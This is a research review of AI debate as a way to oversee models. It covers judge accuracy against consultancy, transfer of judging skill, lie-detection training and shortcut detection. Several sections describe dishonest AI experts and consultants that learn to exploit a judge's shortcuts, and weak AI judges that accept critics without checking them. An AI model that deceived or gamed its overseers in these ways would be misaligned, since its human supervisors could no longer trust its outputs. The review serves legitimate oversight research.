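Judges are nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points remain when the experts never see each other's arguments. At most, the other two points, about nine questions out of 433, could come from the experts answering each other. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no chance to reply, were judged as accurately as debates with two.

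Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to matter much to their judge. It could still matter in other debates, because a small model may be bad at finding the flaw in an opponent's case, and skilled people may be better at it. In the debate between people about *The Cool War*, the judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 60% to 99% after one debater pointed out that the other's evidence came too early in the story. The judge noted that the opponent had not contested this.

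Single consultancy does badly partly because AI judges tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Before its additional training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant is right in only 50 sessions out of 100, a judge who agrees in 72 must be wrong in at least 22, so its accuracy can't exceed 78%. Arnesen and colleagues report that the AI judge in the study by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps its accuracy below 60%. Debate removes this bias because the judge cannot agree with both sides. Some of AI judges' gain from debate therefore comes from correcting a bias that people may have to a lesser degree.

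Defenders of debate rely less on its lead over a baseline than on how that lead changes as the experts become more skilled. When Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win, the judge's accuracy rose by four points, but the judge showed no such improvement with consultants. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much text from the story as they had before training. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches had already appeared in the first.

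The consultants also seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge. The researchers showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters who persuaded the first judge also persuaded GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. An expert that trains against a judge can therefore discover and exploit the judge's shortcuts, and an opponent seems to make this harder.

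Khan and colleagues found a similar trend when they made their experts more persuasive. The judge's accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, including for AI judges whose preferences had played no part in selecting the arguments. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous for models at the level of GPT-4. Michael and colleagues also argue for the trend, based on a comparison of people with GPT-4 in which accuracy rose by six points in debate and fell by six in consultancy when people replaced the AI.

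Shortcuts could explain part of that fall. If judges did well with the AI consultant because its lies were easy to detect, their accuracy would drop once it learned to lie well. This supports the case for debate, since a protocol that works only when the expert is clumsy offers little protection against a skilled one. It also means that the comparison with human experts shows the value of an opponent better than the comparison with GPT-4 does.

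Neither main study included paired consultancy with human judges, so nobody knows how many of the ten points would remain if people heard both sides without rebuttal. The closest result is from the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. People who read arguments for both answers before chatting with the model were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted. With about 384 answers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

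## Whether trained judgment carries over to new material

A judge who relies on a shortcut can score as well as a judge with general skill for months, so an experimenter has to change the material to tell them apart. In a transfer test, judges train on one set of cases and then evaluate new cases that lack the training set's artifacts. An untrained group evaluates the same new cases for comparison.

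None of the oversight studies described so far ran a full transfer test, though a few came close. Khan and colleagues gave their judges feedback on 24 questions about magazine articles, and the same judges later got 88% of debates about science fiction right. However, every judge received the training, so its effect is unknown. Some of the same judges also took part in pilots with debates about computer programs, a real change of subject, but the dishonest experts there were so easy to catch that the result is weak evidence.

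In one version of their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether a changed belief carries over by having people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. After the debate, 58.4% chose the true statement, almost the same as the 57.6% among people whose question was about the claim debated.

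The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly above chance and the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody had a chance to become a better judge. If anything carried over, it was a fact about the world, such as that supersonic airliners once existed.

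The remaining evidence on people comes from research on lie detection and the detection of AI-written text. In both fields, people choose between two answers without direct access to the truth, and researchers have studied how training or experience affects their performance. These tasks are analogous to oversight but differ from it in important ways, discussed below.

### How feedback teaches a cue

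A standard model of learning from feedback, the delta rule, gives each cue a strength w. When a judge has to choose between answers A and B, the judge's lean is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where x is 1 if the cue favors A and −1 if it favors B. After the judge learns the correct answer, each strength changes by

Δw = η(y − ŷ)x,

where y is 1 if A was correct and −1 if B was, and η sets the speed of learning. A surprising answer changes the strengths a lot, and an expected one hardly changes them. If there is only one cue and its validity is v, its strength settles near 2v − 1, which is 0 for a worthless cue and 0.4 for one that is right 70% of the time.

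Under this rule, a judge can learn to rely on a cue without understanding why it works. Suppose that in the training cases one debater always has both more quotations and more relevant ones, and that this debater is right 90% of the time. The strengths of the two cues will add up to 0.8, and a judge who started with no preference will give 0.4 to each. If the debater with more relevant quotations has fewer of them in new material, the cues cancel out and this judge is back at 50–50. A judge who started with a strength of 0.4 for quantity will end training with 0.6 for quantity and 0.2 for relevance, and will side with the wrong debater. Training could not correct this preference because both cues always favored the same debater.

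Varied training should help if such cues are reliable in some datasets and misleading in others. If a cue is right in 70% of cases in one dataset and 30% in another, a judge who trains on an equal mixture will learn to ignore it, but will still be rewarded for using a skill that works in both. Adding more datasets does not help if their question writers share the same habits. These are predictions of the model, and none of the studies here compared varied training with uniform training.

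People may also use cues they cannot name. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) combined earlier studies of how people judge whether someone is lying. They compared the behavior people associate with lying to the behavior that actually accompanies it, and concluded that people's intuitive notions are more accurate than their explicit knowledge. This is another reason not to accept judges' explanations of their verdicts without checking them.

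Hartwig and Bond tested whether people are poor at catching liars because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. They concluded that the main problem is the weakness of the signs, which may limit how much anyone can learn. Making liars behave more differently from honest people would therefore help more than telling judges what to look for.

### Teaching people to catch liars

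In a typical lie-detection study, people watch recordings and judge whether each speaker is lying. Without training, they are right about 54% of the time. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies, with 3,614 participants, that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) puts the usual gain at four or five percentage points, or about one more correct answer in every 20.

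Hauch and colleagues sorted the training programs by content.

| What the training taught | Studies | Gain in accuracy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Signs in body language and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Signs in what the speaker says, such as detail and logical structure | 7 | 0.65 |

Training people to attend to content helped most, which is encouraging for oversight, where judges mostly read arguments. But most of the content programs taught people to recognize the truth, while every other program whose purpose is known taught them to recognize lies, so the effect of the kind of training is hard to separate from the effect of its purpose.

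Much of the gain came from a change in which answer people preferred. Across the studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved the detection of lies (0.42) but not of truths (0.06). Programs that taught signs of truthfulness improved the detection of truths (0.78) more than lies (0.25). A person who becomes more suspicious will catch more liars and doubt more honest people, without getting any better at telling them apart. Levine cites accuracy rising from 49% to 55% on lies and falling from 58% to 56% on truths, a net gain of two points when lies and truths are equally common.

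A judge in consultancy can make the same shift by trusting the consultant less. In the New York study, judges were right more often when GPT-4 was lying than when it was honest, as we would expect if they had learned to distrust it. Judges have less opportunity to do this in debate, because a judge who distrusts both experts equally still has to choose between them.

Feedback alone had a small effect, which seems to contradict the idea that feedback teaches cues. Most of that effect came from one study, and without that study the gain falls to 0.06, which is not significant. Hauch and colleagues point out that these participants were told whether they had been right but not which signs they should have used.

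The signs of lying are also so weak that judges could rarely learn them from a few dozen cases. Among the cues Levine lists as tested at least ten times, the strongest were that liars gave fewer details and sounded less certain. On each, liars and honest people differed by 0.30 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, a judge using one of these cues would be right at most about 56% of the time. By the calculation in the previous section, the judge would need more than 400 cases to establish that the cue works better than guessing. Participants in the training studies judged about 20 statements on average.

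Debate judges can be in a better position to learn than people trained to detect lies. Some judges saw many more cases, and a model's refusal to defend a wrong answer is a far stronger cue than a nervous voice. The failure of feedback to improve lie detection is therefore weak evidence that oversight judges learn no shortcuts.

### The bogus-training experiments

Most studies of lie-detection training compare people who took a course with people who did nothing, so they cannot show whether the content of the course mattered. In 2005, Levine and colleagues ran experiments with a third group that took a bogus course on behavior with no known connection to lying. If simply taking a course helps by making people watch more critically, the bogus course should help too.

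The recordings showed two speakers, each of whom told four truths and four lies. In the first experiment, the genuine course taught four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. The people who took it did worst, and the bogus group did best. The bogus group's lead did not replicate in a second experiment.

To find out why the genuine course had failed, the researchers measured the speakers' behavior in the recordings. Three of the four cues it taught did differ between truths and lies, but in the opposite direction from what the course taught, so applying the lesson correctly led people toward wrong answers. The lesson came from a whole research literature, yet it did not transfer to these recordings.

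For the final experiment, the researchers built the genuine course around the cues that worked in these recordings. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, people with bogus training 56% and people with genuine training 58%. Taking any course thus accounted for six of the eight percentage points gained, and the cues added at most two. Both courses made people call more statements lies, and only accuracy on lies improved.

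A course based on the test recordings teaches dataset artifacts directly. An experimenter who had compared only the genuinely trained group with the untrained group would have reported a successful training program. The cues in these recordings pointed the opposite way from those in most earlier studies, so the same trainees might well have done worse than untrained people on other material, though the researchers did not test this.

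The bogus group is also a reason for caution in oversight studies, because judges who improve after training may simply be reading more carefully. Careful reading could be a modest general skill. In a debate study, adding a group that practiced with feedback on irrelevant features would help separate careful reading from knowledge of the cues.

### Cues that work only where researchers found them

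Levine argues that lie-detection cues are unreliable far beyond one set of recordings. He describes a 2014 analysis by Hartwig and Bond of 144 results, in which a statistical combination of all the cues measured in a study separated truths from lies 67.9% of the time on average. Almost every study found something that worked, but no single cue has proved strong and consistent across studies, and a cue's average effect tends to shrink as more researchers examine it.

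He attributes this to overfitting, which means choosing a rule because it fits the data at hand, including its chance patterns. Suppose researchers measure ten worthless cues in 100 interviews and keep the best one, using it in whichever direction works. By luck alone, it will be right in about 59 of the 100. In the next 100 interviews, a different cue would be best. A judge who tries many hunches and keeps those that feedback seems to confirm does something similar.

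Chance is only part of the explanation, because judges can also learn cues that are real in one dataset but don't apply elsewhere. In the bogus-training recordings, truths and lies differed by 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations on the cues that distinguished them, but the two speakers differed by as much as 2.72. The meaning of a cue also changed with the speaker and the statement. Someone who learned to read these two people would have learned very little about a third. Debate studies that use a few experts, or many copies of one model, can lead judges to learn cues that are just as specific.

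Levine also describes a more successful transfer. In a 2014 field experiment at international airports, Ormerod and Dando trained security agents for two weeks in one of two methods, then sent people posing as passengers through screening. Agents who looked for suspicious behavior caught 3% of these mock passengers, while agents who had learned an active method based on what passengers said caught about two thirds.

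The content-based method worked on live passengers rather than a fixed set of recordings, so a habit peculiar to the training material is unlikely to explain its success. The comparison is incomplete because Levine reports only how many impostors the agents caught, and a method that makes agents suspect more people will catch more impostors but also stop more genuine travelers. With that reservation, the result supports advice like the New York participants' suggestion to ask consultants questions and check the answers, over advice about an expert's manner.

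### Learning to spot AI-written text

Experience seems to carry over well in detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to label 300 non-fiction articles as written by a person or by AI. The AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

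These people had no special training for the task and received no feedback during it, so they must have acquired their ability before the experiment. It held up across the three models tested and against attempts to disguise the text by paraphrasing it or making it sound more human. Most of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tried did significantly worse.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If the five had made their mistakes independently, each would have needed an accuracy of only about 93% for the majority to make one error in 300 articles. That is still impressive, and since people tend to misjudge the same articles, the individuals were probably more accurate than this. The experiment cannot establish that using chatbots caused the skill, because people who write with them a lot may have been more attentive readers to begin with.

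The experts relied heavily on particular words and phrases but also noticed more complex features that automatic detectors struggle to assess. A developer can remove vocabulary cues in the next model, as happened with some of GPT-4's weaknesses as a debater. Paraphrasing may have failed to fool the experts because they were familiar with several features, or because it left enough telltale words in place.

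According to *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022), Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that training people to evaluate text by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised their accuracy only to about 50%. The paper also cites earlier findings that people mainly notice mistakes in meaning, while automatic detectors rely more on statistical patterns. If so, as models make fewer of these mistakes, people lose their best cue and have to learn new ones.

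The two results involve different models as well as people with different lengths of experience, so they do not isolate the effect of practice. Short training may have failed because GPT-3 imitated many kinds of writing and gave people little to recognize, whereas the chatbots of 2024 had a recognizable style.

Dugan and colleagues turned the task into a game that could show more precisely what people learn. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players read a passage one sentence at a time, knowing that a person wrote the beginning, and try to identify where a machine took over. A vague feeling about the whole passage isn't enough to do well, because players have to pick a particular sentence. The researchers also examined which errors distinguish generated text from real text and whether players noticed them, which is close to testing whether people had learned the valid cues. In a 2020 version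 of the game, text generated by models could fool people for a sentence or two.

These findings provide only limited evidence about oversight. Detecting AI-written text is a question of style, so a telltale phrase is legitimate evidence. A debate judge, however, has to decide which answer is true, and both debaters may be copies of one model with the same style. A judge as skilled as the frequent chatbot users could recognize that the model wrote both arguments and have no better idea which answer is true.

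### A judge model trained on human debates

Researchers can use language models as judges and train them from a known starting point. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) suggests that models do poorly as judges partly because judging a debate is unlike the question answering they were trained for. It proposes fine-tuning, which means training them further on examples of judging. Khan and colleagues had already tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, using 569 samples from the debates between people in the New York study.

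The researchers first deleted the human judge's last comment from each transcript, because judges often wrote that they were leaning toward one answer, and a model could have learned to copy the hint. After training to produce only the letter of the correct answer, the model was about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger judge that had not been trained for the task. Training the model to imitate the judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy.

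Shortcut learning would produce this pattern. Training on the answer alone rewards any feature of the text that predicts the answer, even one a person wouldn't accept as a reason. When the model is also trained on the reasoning, it has to reach its verdict through the reasons judges wrote down, which may leave out cues that helped them without their noticing.

Several other explanations fit equally well. One is the researchers' view that the model was bad at deliberating. The human reasoning was also less reliable than the official answers. Judges were wrong in 16% of debates between people, so about one in six of the human explanations argued for the wrong answer, unless the team left those cases out. The model trained on answers may also have become used to an unfamiliar task.

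The test material makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Both the training and test debates used QuALITY questions, so learning a habit of the question writers would have helped the model in both. Khan and colleagues otherwise used AI debaters throughout, so the test probably involved a change from human to AI experts. In that case the gain is less likely to come from the mannerisms of the New York debaters. Both teams also took questions from the same parts of QuALITY, so the model may have been trained on some of the test questions and their answers, unless Khan and colleagues removed them.

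The same experiments also suggest that a judge can improve just by learning what the task involves. When Khan and colleagues placed a few judged debates before each new one, without further training, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by up to six points. Two to four examples worked best, and adding more either didn't help or lowered accuracy. That is far too few debates to establish a cue of ordinary strength, so the examples more likely showed the model how to approach a debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing from the examples, although it did gain from the 569 samples. It may have needed the extra practice to learn the task, or enough cases to find a shortcut, and only a test on questions from outside QuALITY could distinguish the two explanations.

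## How researchers detect shortcuts and design them out

Researchers can look for shortcuts in judges' verdicts without relying on the judges' explanations of how they decided. For every session, researchers need to record the judge's answer, the correct answer, the answer each suspected cue favored, and how many earlier judgments the judge had received feedback on.

### Modeling every verdict

Logistic regression estimates how several factors together change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether the judge picks answer A. For a single cue, the model is

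P(judge picks A) = σ(α + β₁T + β₂C + γ₁nT + γ₂nC).

As in the analysis of the detective debates, σ converts any number into a probability. T is 1 if A is correct and −1 if B is. C is 1 if the cue favors A, −1 if it favors B, and 0 if it favors neither. n is the number of earlier judgments on which the judge received feedback, and α measures a general preference for A. Each further cue adds two terms of its own.

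The β coefficients describe the judgments of someone with no practice, and the γ coefficients describe how practice changes those judgments. If γ₁ is positive, judges follow the truth more closely as they gain experience, which means their skill is growing. If γ₂ is positive, experience makes them follow the cue more closely, whether or not the cue is right.

Suppose that β₁ is 1, β₂ is 0.2, γ₁ is 0 and γ₂ is 0.02, so judges learn only to trust the cue. If the cue is right in 70% of cases and α is zero, a new judge will be right 74.5% of the time and a judge with 40 earlier judgments 76.7% of the time. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but in the cases where the cue is wrong it falls from 69% to 50%.

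Existing analyses include parts of this model. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of a cue but did not need a practice term, because each person judged one debate. Michael and colleagues let accuracy vary with the judge and the protocol but included no cues. A full analysis should also give each judge their own coefficients, because 20 verdicts from one person are not 20 independent observations.

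The regression's main weakness is that γ₁ measures skill only if the researcher has listed every cue that matters. If honest debaters tend to sound calmer and nobody has coded their tone, judges who learn to trust calm debaters will raise γ₁, and the researcher will mistake a shortcut for skill. The opposite mistake is to try dozens of cues and report the few whose use seems to grow. Liu and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the study and corrected for testing four manipulations at once, and a researcher could do the same with a list of cues.

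Researchers also have to separate the effect of practice from other changes over time. Participants in the New York study gained experience as debaters and judges at the same time, so the debates may have improved along with the verdicts. Giving each judge the questions in a different random order keeps easier or harder questions from systematically coming late, and using unchanged AI experts throughout keeps the debaters from improving.

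A study the size of the New York one would probably miss the effect in the example. With 413 judgments, about 22 per judge, the standard error of γ₂ would be about 0.02, as large as the effect. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would take roughly 3,200 judgments from more than 140 judges at 22 each, but only about 800 from 18 judges at 44 each, because more of the change appears in a longer record. These figures ignore differences between judges, which matter more when there are only 18 of them.

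### Cases where the cue is right and cases where it is wrong

A simpler check is to compare the judge's accuracy on cases where the cue agrees with the correct answer and cases where it conflicts. The earlier judge settles half of the questions from the evidence and follows a cue of 70% validity on the rest. This judge is always right when the cue is correct, but only 50% of the time when it is wrong, because only the evidence then leads to the right answer. The overall score is still 85%, since the cue is correct in 70% of cases.

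Giving the two groups equal weight produces an accuracy of 75%, which is exactly what the judge would score by flipping a coin whenever the evidence ran out. The same correction works for any validity, since

½[k + (1 − k)] + ½k = k + (1 − k)/2,

where k is again the share of questions that the evidence settles. It also reveals harm that the overall score hides. A judge who follows the cue over the evidence on a fifth of the settled questions has an overall score of 82%, but an equally weighted score of 70%, five points worse than a judge who never learned the cue.

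Khan and colleagues applied the same calculation to the consultant's recommendation instead of the cue. Random assignment had given some judges more honest consultants than others, so the researchers calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two. As a result, a trusting judge did not score higher just for being assigned more honest consultants.

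Equal weighting assumes that the evidence is equally good in both groups, which is probably false if the cue is the number of quotations. An honest debater is likely to quote more than the opponent when the story offers plenty of support, so cases where the cue agrees with the correct answer may be easier even for a judge who never counts quotations. If such a judge can work out the answer in 60% of those cases and 40% of the others, and guesses at random between the two answers on the rest, their accuracy will be 80% and 70%, a gap that doesn't come from a shortcut. Comparing new judges with practiced ones can help explain a gap. If new judges already show it, it may reflect difficulty or a bias they already had, while a gap that widens with practice suggests learning.

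Sessions in which a cue points to the wrong answer are also scarce. A cue that points to an answer in 60% of sessions and is right in 70% of those is wrong in only 18% of all sessions. In the New York study, that would be about 28 of the 154 debates between people. If judges were right in half of those, the margin of error on their accuracy would be almost 19 percentage points either way.

### Changing the material late in the experiment

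Both checks depend on the researcher's list of cues. A transfer test at the end of the experiment can catch cues that nobody listed, if the new material lacks them. The trained judges should get no feedback on the test cases, since feedback would let them unlearn the shortcut during the test. The new judges used for comparison should have the same instructions and work in the same weeks.

The table shows what four kinds of judges would score if a new judge could answer half of the questions from the evidence. In the reversed material, the cue that was right 70% of the time is right only 30% of the time.

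| Judge | Original material | Reversed cue | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, guesses when the evidence runs out | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Has learned the cue and nothing else | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Has learned to settle 70% of questions from the evidence | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Settles 60% from the evidence and uses the cue on the rest | 88% | 72% | 80% |

The judge who learned only the cue and the judge who learned only to use the evidence score the same on the original material, but their scores differ by 20 points when the cue is reversed. The last judge learned the cue but also gained some real skill. This judge scores best on the original material and worse than a new judge when the cue is reversed, so the gain in skill is visible only on material without the cue.

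To create reversed items, a researcher must know which cue to reverse. For debates between AI models, a researcher could use the method of Liu and colleagues, who rewrote only one side's speeches. To reverse a quotation cue, a researcher could give the dishonest debater more room to quote, or select existing debates in which the dishonest side quoted more. Debates selected this way may be harder, which is one reason to test new judges too.

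Researchers would need far fewer judgments if they made the cue wrong in every test item and hid these items among ordinary ones. Detecting the ten-point gap between new judges and those who learned only the cue would take about 330 judgments from each group. If the cue is always wrong, the gap grows to 25 points and about 60 judgments per group are enough.

A new dataset removes the habits of the original question writers, and new debaters remove the habits of the original debaters, even if the researcher never noticed them. Changing one at a time is better because, if accuracy falls after both have changed, the researcher will know that something the judges learned did not transfer but not whether it came from the questions or the debaters.

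Khan and colleagues came close to testing their judges with new debaters, but they did not bring in new judges. Over seven preparatory experiments and the main test, they changed the models, prompts and word limits, and judges who only read the debates were right 86% to 92% of the time. In a later run with weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The weaker debaters may have argued less well for the true answer, or the judges' habits may have worked better with GPT-4 than with other models. Testing new judges on the same 32 questions would have helped to separate these explanations.

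### Safeguards and what they cost

Researchers can also remove a cue before judges learn it. The table lists the main safeguards in use, the cue each one blocks, and the drawbacks of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Used by | What it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer positions | Khan and colleagues | Correct answers that tend to come first or second | Almost none |
| Limits on words or characters | Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues | Large differences in length | Less room to explain a complicated point |
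| Swapped sides | Carro and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues for AI judges | Speaking order or position | Twice as many judgments |
| One question per story for each judge | Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues | Facts remembered from an earlier session | Few usable questions |
| Hidden identities | Michael and colleagues | A debater's reputation | Judges cannot use what they know about a debater's reliability |
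| Releasing both speeches together | Michael and colleagues | The longer time that liars often take | The judge waits for the slower writer |
| No feedback after initial training | Khan and colleagues | Cues that feedback would confirm | Slower learning of real skill |
| Selecting judges by agreement and explanations | Khan and colleagues | A preference for judges who have found the dataset's cues | Judges who share a shortcut also agree |
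| One debate per judge | Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Anything learned from earlier debates | Hundreds of participants, none of them practiced |

Randomizing the answers' positions is the simplest safeguard, but it only stops position from predicting which answer is correct. A judge who prefers the first answer can still choose it, which adds errors without favoring either side. By also swapping the sides, researchers can see which verdicts depend on position. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A person would remember the first reading, so the two versions need different human judges. Carro and colleagues swapped the sides to turn their 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

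Length limits can still leave one side's argument much longer than the other's. Khan and colleagues asked their models for 100 words per argument and discarded anything outside the range of 70 to 150, so one side could write twice as much as the other. They adopted the limits mainly because AI judges favored long arguments, but the limits may make judging harder for people. In a survey during the preparatory phase, 56% of the judges said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. In early trials, Michael and colleagues found that short limits sometimes made it hard to write a coherent argument, while debaters did not always use all the space that longer limits allowed.

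One of the preparatory experiments compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, the same range as in the other experiments. This suggests that short debates don't make judges much less accurate, but both debaters in a session wrote to the same length, so the experiment couldn't test whether people favor the longer side.

Allowing each judge only one question per story uses up material quickly. Khan and colleagues had 200 questions for human experiments, and their seven preparatory experiments used 144 of them. Setting some aside for a late test with reversed cues would have left fewer for everything else. Michael and colleagues got more use out of each story by having two or three participants read it while the others judged questions about it. They sometimes also ran several debates on the same question with different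 judges.

Identities are hard to hide in a group of 19 people, most of whom belonged to the same university debate team or research team. Michael and colleagues seem to have expected this, since their post-session form asked participants whether they knew or could guess who else had taken part. The answers could be included in the regression. If judges did better when they had recognized the debater, they were probably using reputation as a cue.

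Releasing both speeches together hides a delay only in debate, since a consultant has no opponent. Judges in consultancy might therefore have taken a slow answer as a sign of lying, which would have raised their accuracy and made the gain from debate look smaller. Nobody reports whether judges did this. Showing every reply after the same fixed delay would remove the cue but make sessions longer.

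Khan and colleagues did not select judges for accuracy, because they wanted a procedure that would work without known answers. This also helps guard against artifacts, since the most accurate judges could include some who had found a cue in the questions.

Selecting judges by how often they agree only partly guards against shortcuts. If two judges settle the same half of the questions from the evidence and flip coins on the other half, they will agree on about 75% of all questions. If they follow the same cue on the other half instead, they will agree on every question. Selecting by agreement would therefore favor the judges with the shortcut. This could happen even without any feedback if the shortcut is one people already have, such as a preference for confident prose. Requiring good explanations offers some protection, although judges can write good explanations for verdicts they reached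 in other ways.

Khan and colleagues also recommend giving honest and dishonest debaters identical instructions, as in the code pilots. This prevents researchers from coaching the dishonest debater, which may then be less dangerous than the deceptive systems the experiments are supposed to represent.

### The dispute over feedback

Michael and colleagues gave judges the correct answer after every session because they wanted to see how well debate works when everyone plays it well. They describe this as getting close to the Nash equilibrium between people in debate, where no participant could do better by changing strategy alone. They had only a few hundred sessions, so they needed judges to learn quickly from their mistakes. Results from beginners who repeat the same errors would be weak evidence about debate between skilled people.

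The researchers' error analysis partly supports giving judges feedback. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, and feedback could plausibly correct that habit. The researchers also suggest requiring judges to wait one more round, which would correct the habit without revealing any answers.

Khan and colleagues withheld feedback after the initial training. They mainly wanted to compare protocols, which is harder when judges improve during the comparison. Michael and colleagues gave feedback, but they accept that it may not be available when people use debate to supervise a real system, because nobody will know the correct answers. For judges who will work under those conditions, accuracy without continuing feedback is the more realistic measure.

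Even without feedback, judges can learn by treating their own verdicts as the truth. Suppose a judge answers half the questions from the evidence and follows a worthless cue on the rest. The cue matches the judge's verdict on half of the questions answered from evidence and on all the others, so it seems to be right 75% of the time. With feedback, the judge would see that it is right only half the time. Withholding feedback protects against cues that work in the dataset, but it can preserve useless habits that judges already have.

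How much real skill judges learn from feedback is just as uncertain. Judges in the New York study learned the result each time, but they were still overconfident when they gave an answer a probability of 90% or more. Many saw only a few dozen cases, which may be too few to correct this bias, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

One compromise is to give feedback only on a training set in which every known cue is right half of the time. Under the delta rule, the strength of such a cue settles at zero, while judges are still rewarded for using the evidence. To balance the cue described earlier, which is right in 42% of sessions and wrong in 18%, the researcher would have to drop about a quarter of all sessions, and balancing several cues at once would mean dropping more. Balancing also does nothing about cues that nobody has noticed.

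An experiment could settle much of the dispute by giving feedback to a random half of the judges, then testing all of them on the original material and on new material without its cues. If feedback mainly teaches skill, the judges who received it will do better than the others on both. If it mainly teaches shortcuts, they will do better only on the original material.

Michael and colleagues propose giving skilled people continuous feedback while they judge many debates, then training an AI judge on their verdicts and training AI debaters to persuade that judge. If the people learned a shortcut, the AI judge could learn it too, and training would reward the debaters for exploiting it. The researchers plan to use questions from many subjects and to keep checking the AI judge against people as the debaters improve. This would reduce the risk, but it would not remove habits that feedback rewards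 in every subject.

### When removing a cue removes evidence

Some cues are also evidence, so equalizing them can leave the judge with less useful information. Suppose a story has three passages that support the correct answer and one that supports the distractor. If a rule allows each side one quotation, the honest debater must leave out two good ones. If the rule instead requires three from each side, the dishonest debater must add two that do not support the distractor. Requiring three seems better because the judge can't identify the correct answer by counting quotations, but will notice on reading them that two are irrelevant.

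But requiring debaters to quote can also deprive the judge of useful evidence. When a debater is free to quote and doesn't, the judge can reasonably suspect that there is nothing to quote. That inference is sound if the debater is competent and wants to win, but it was unreliable with GPT-4, which quoted little even when it was right. Requiring debaters to quote equally would prevent that mistake with unskilled debaters, but judges would also lose the sound inference with skilled ones.

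The two main studies avoid most of this problem because they cap how much each side may quote or write without requiring equal amounts. Judges can therefore still use the number of quotations as a cue. It would be sensible to leave ordinary debates alone, record how much each side quotes, and equalize or reverse the amounts only in test items. Researchers could then check whether judges are counting quotations without depriving them of evidence in the rest of the experiment.

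Judges are also sometimes right to use information that they should have in real life. A supervisor may be right to trust a system with a good record more than one with a bad record, but judges can't do this in the experiment with hidden identities. Hiding identities makes sense for testing how well people judge arguments. To measure how accurate supervision would be in practice, the experimenter could show judges a debater's record, provided they would really have that record.

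### Checking a critique or trusting it

None of the safeguards in the table prevents a judge from believing an expert just because the expert seems competent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model answered a programming problem or a grid puzzle and defended its answer. A copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, other runs left out the critic, so the judge heard only the model defending its own answer.

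The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which weights recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones equally, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and had no significant effect in the other two. In those two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without checking it.

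In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report how often judges did their own checking, counting only cases where they reached the correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges checked at least 91% of the time with the critic present. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, one of the two judges that did not benefit, checked in 82% of cases without a critic, 31% in a full debate and 16% when it saw only the critic's first message. For the other, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. These two judges seem to have checked less because a critic was present.

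A judge can also appear to check a program without checking it properly. In one case, a program gave a wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of test cases that included zero, but wrongly treated the program as having a special rule for that input. It then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence. A researcher who identified careful verdicts only by whether they included a table of checks would have misclassified this one.

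Elasky and colleagues advise running two checks before using debate on a new kind of task. The first is to measure, on a small set of cases with known answers, whether the critic distinguishes correct from wrong answers better than the judge does alone. The second is to run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or just accepts or paraphrases them. If either check fails, they think more rounds are unlikely to help. In the three successful pairings, a single message from the critic worked about as well as a full debate.

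The evidence for this advice comes from only five pairings of AI models, on tasks that a computer can check. The two judges that checked least were also among the weaker models, so checking may be a sign of general ability rather than a separate cause of success. Nobody has yet measured this in people.

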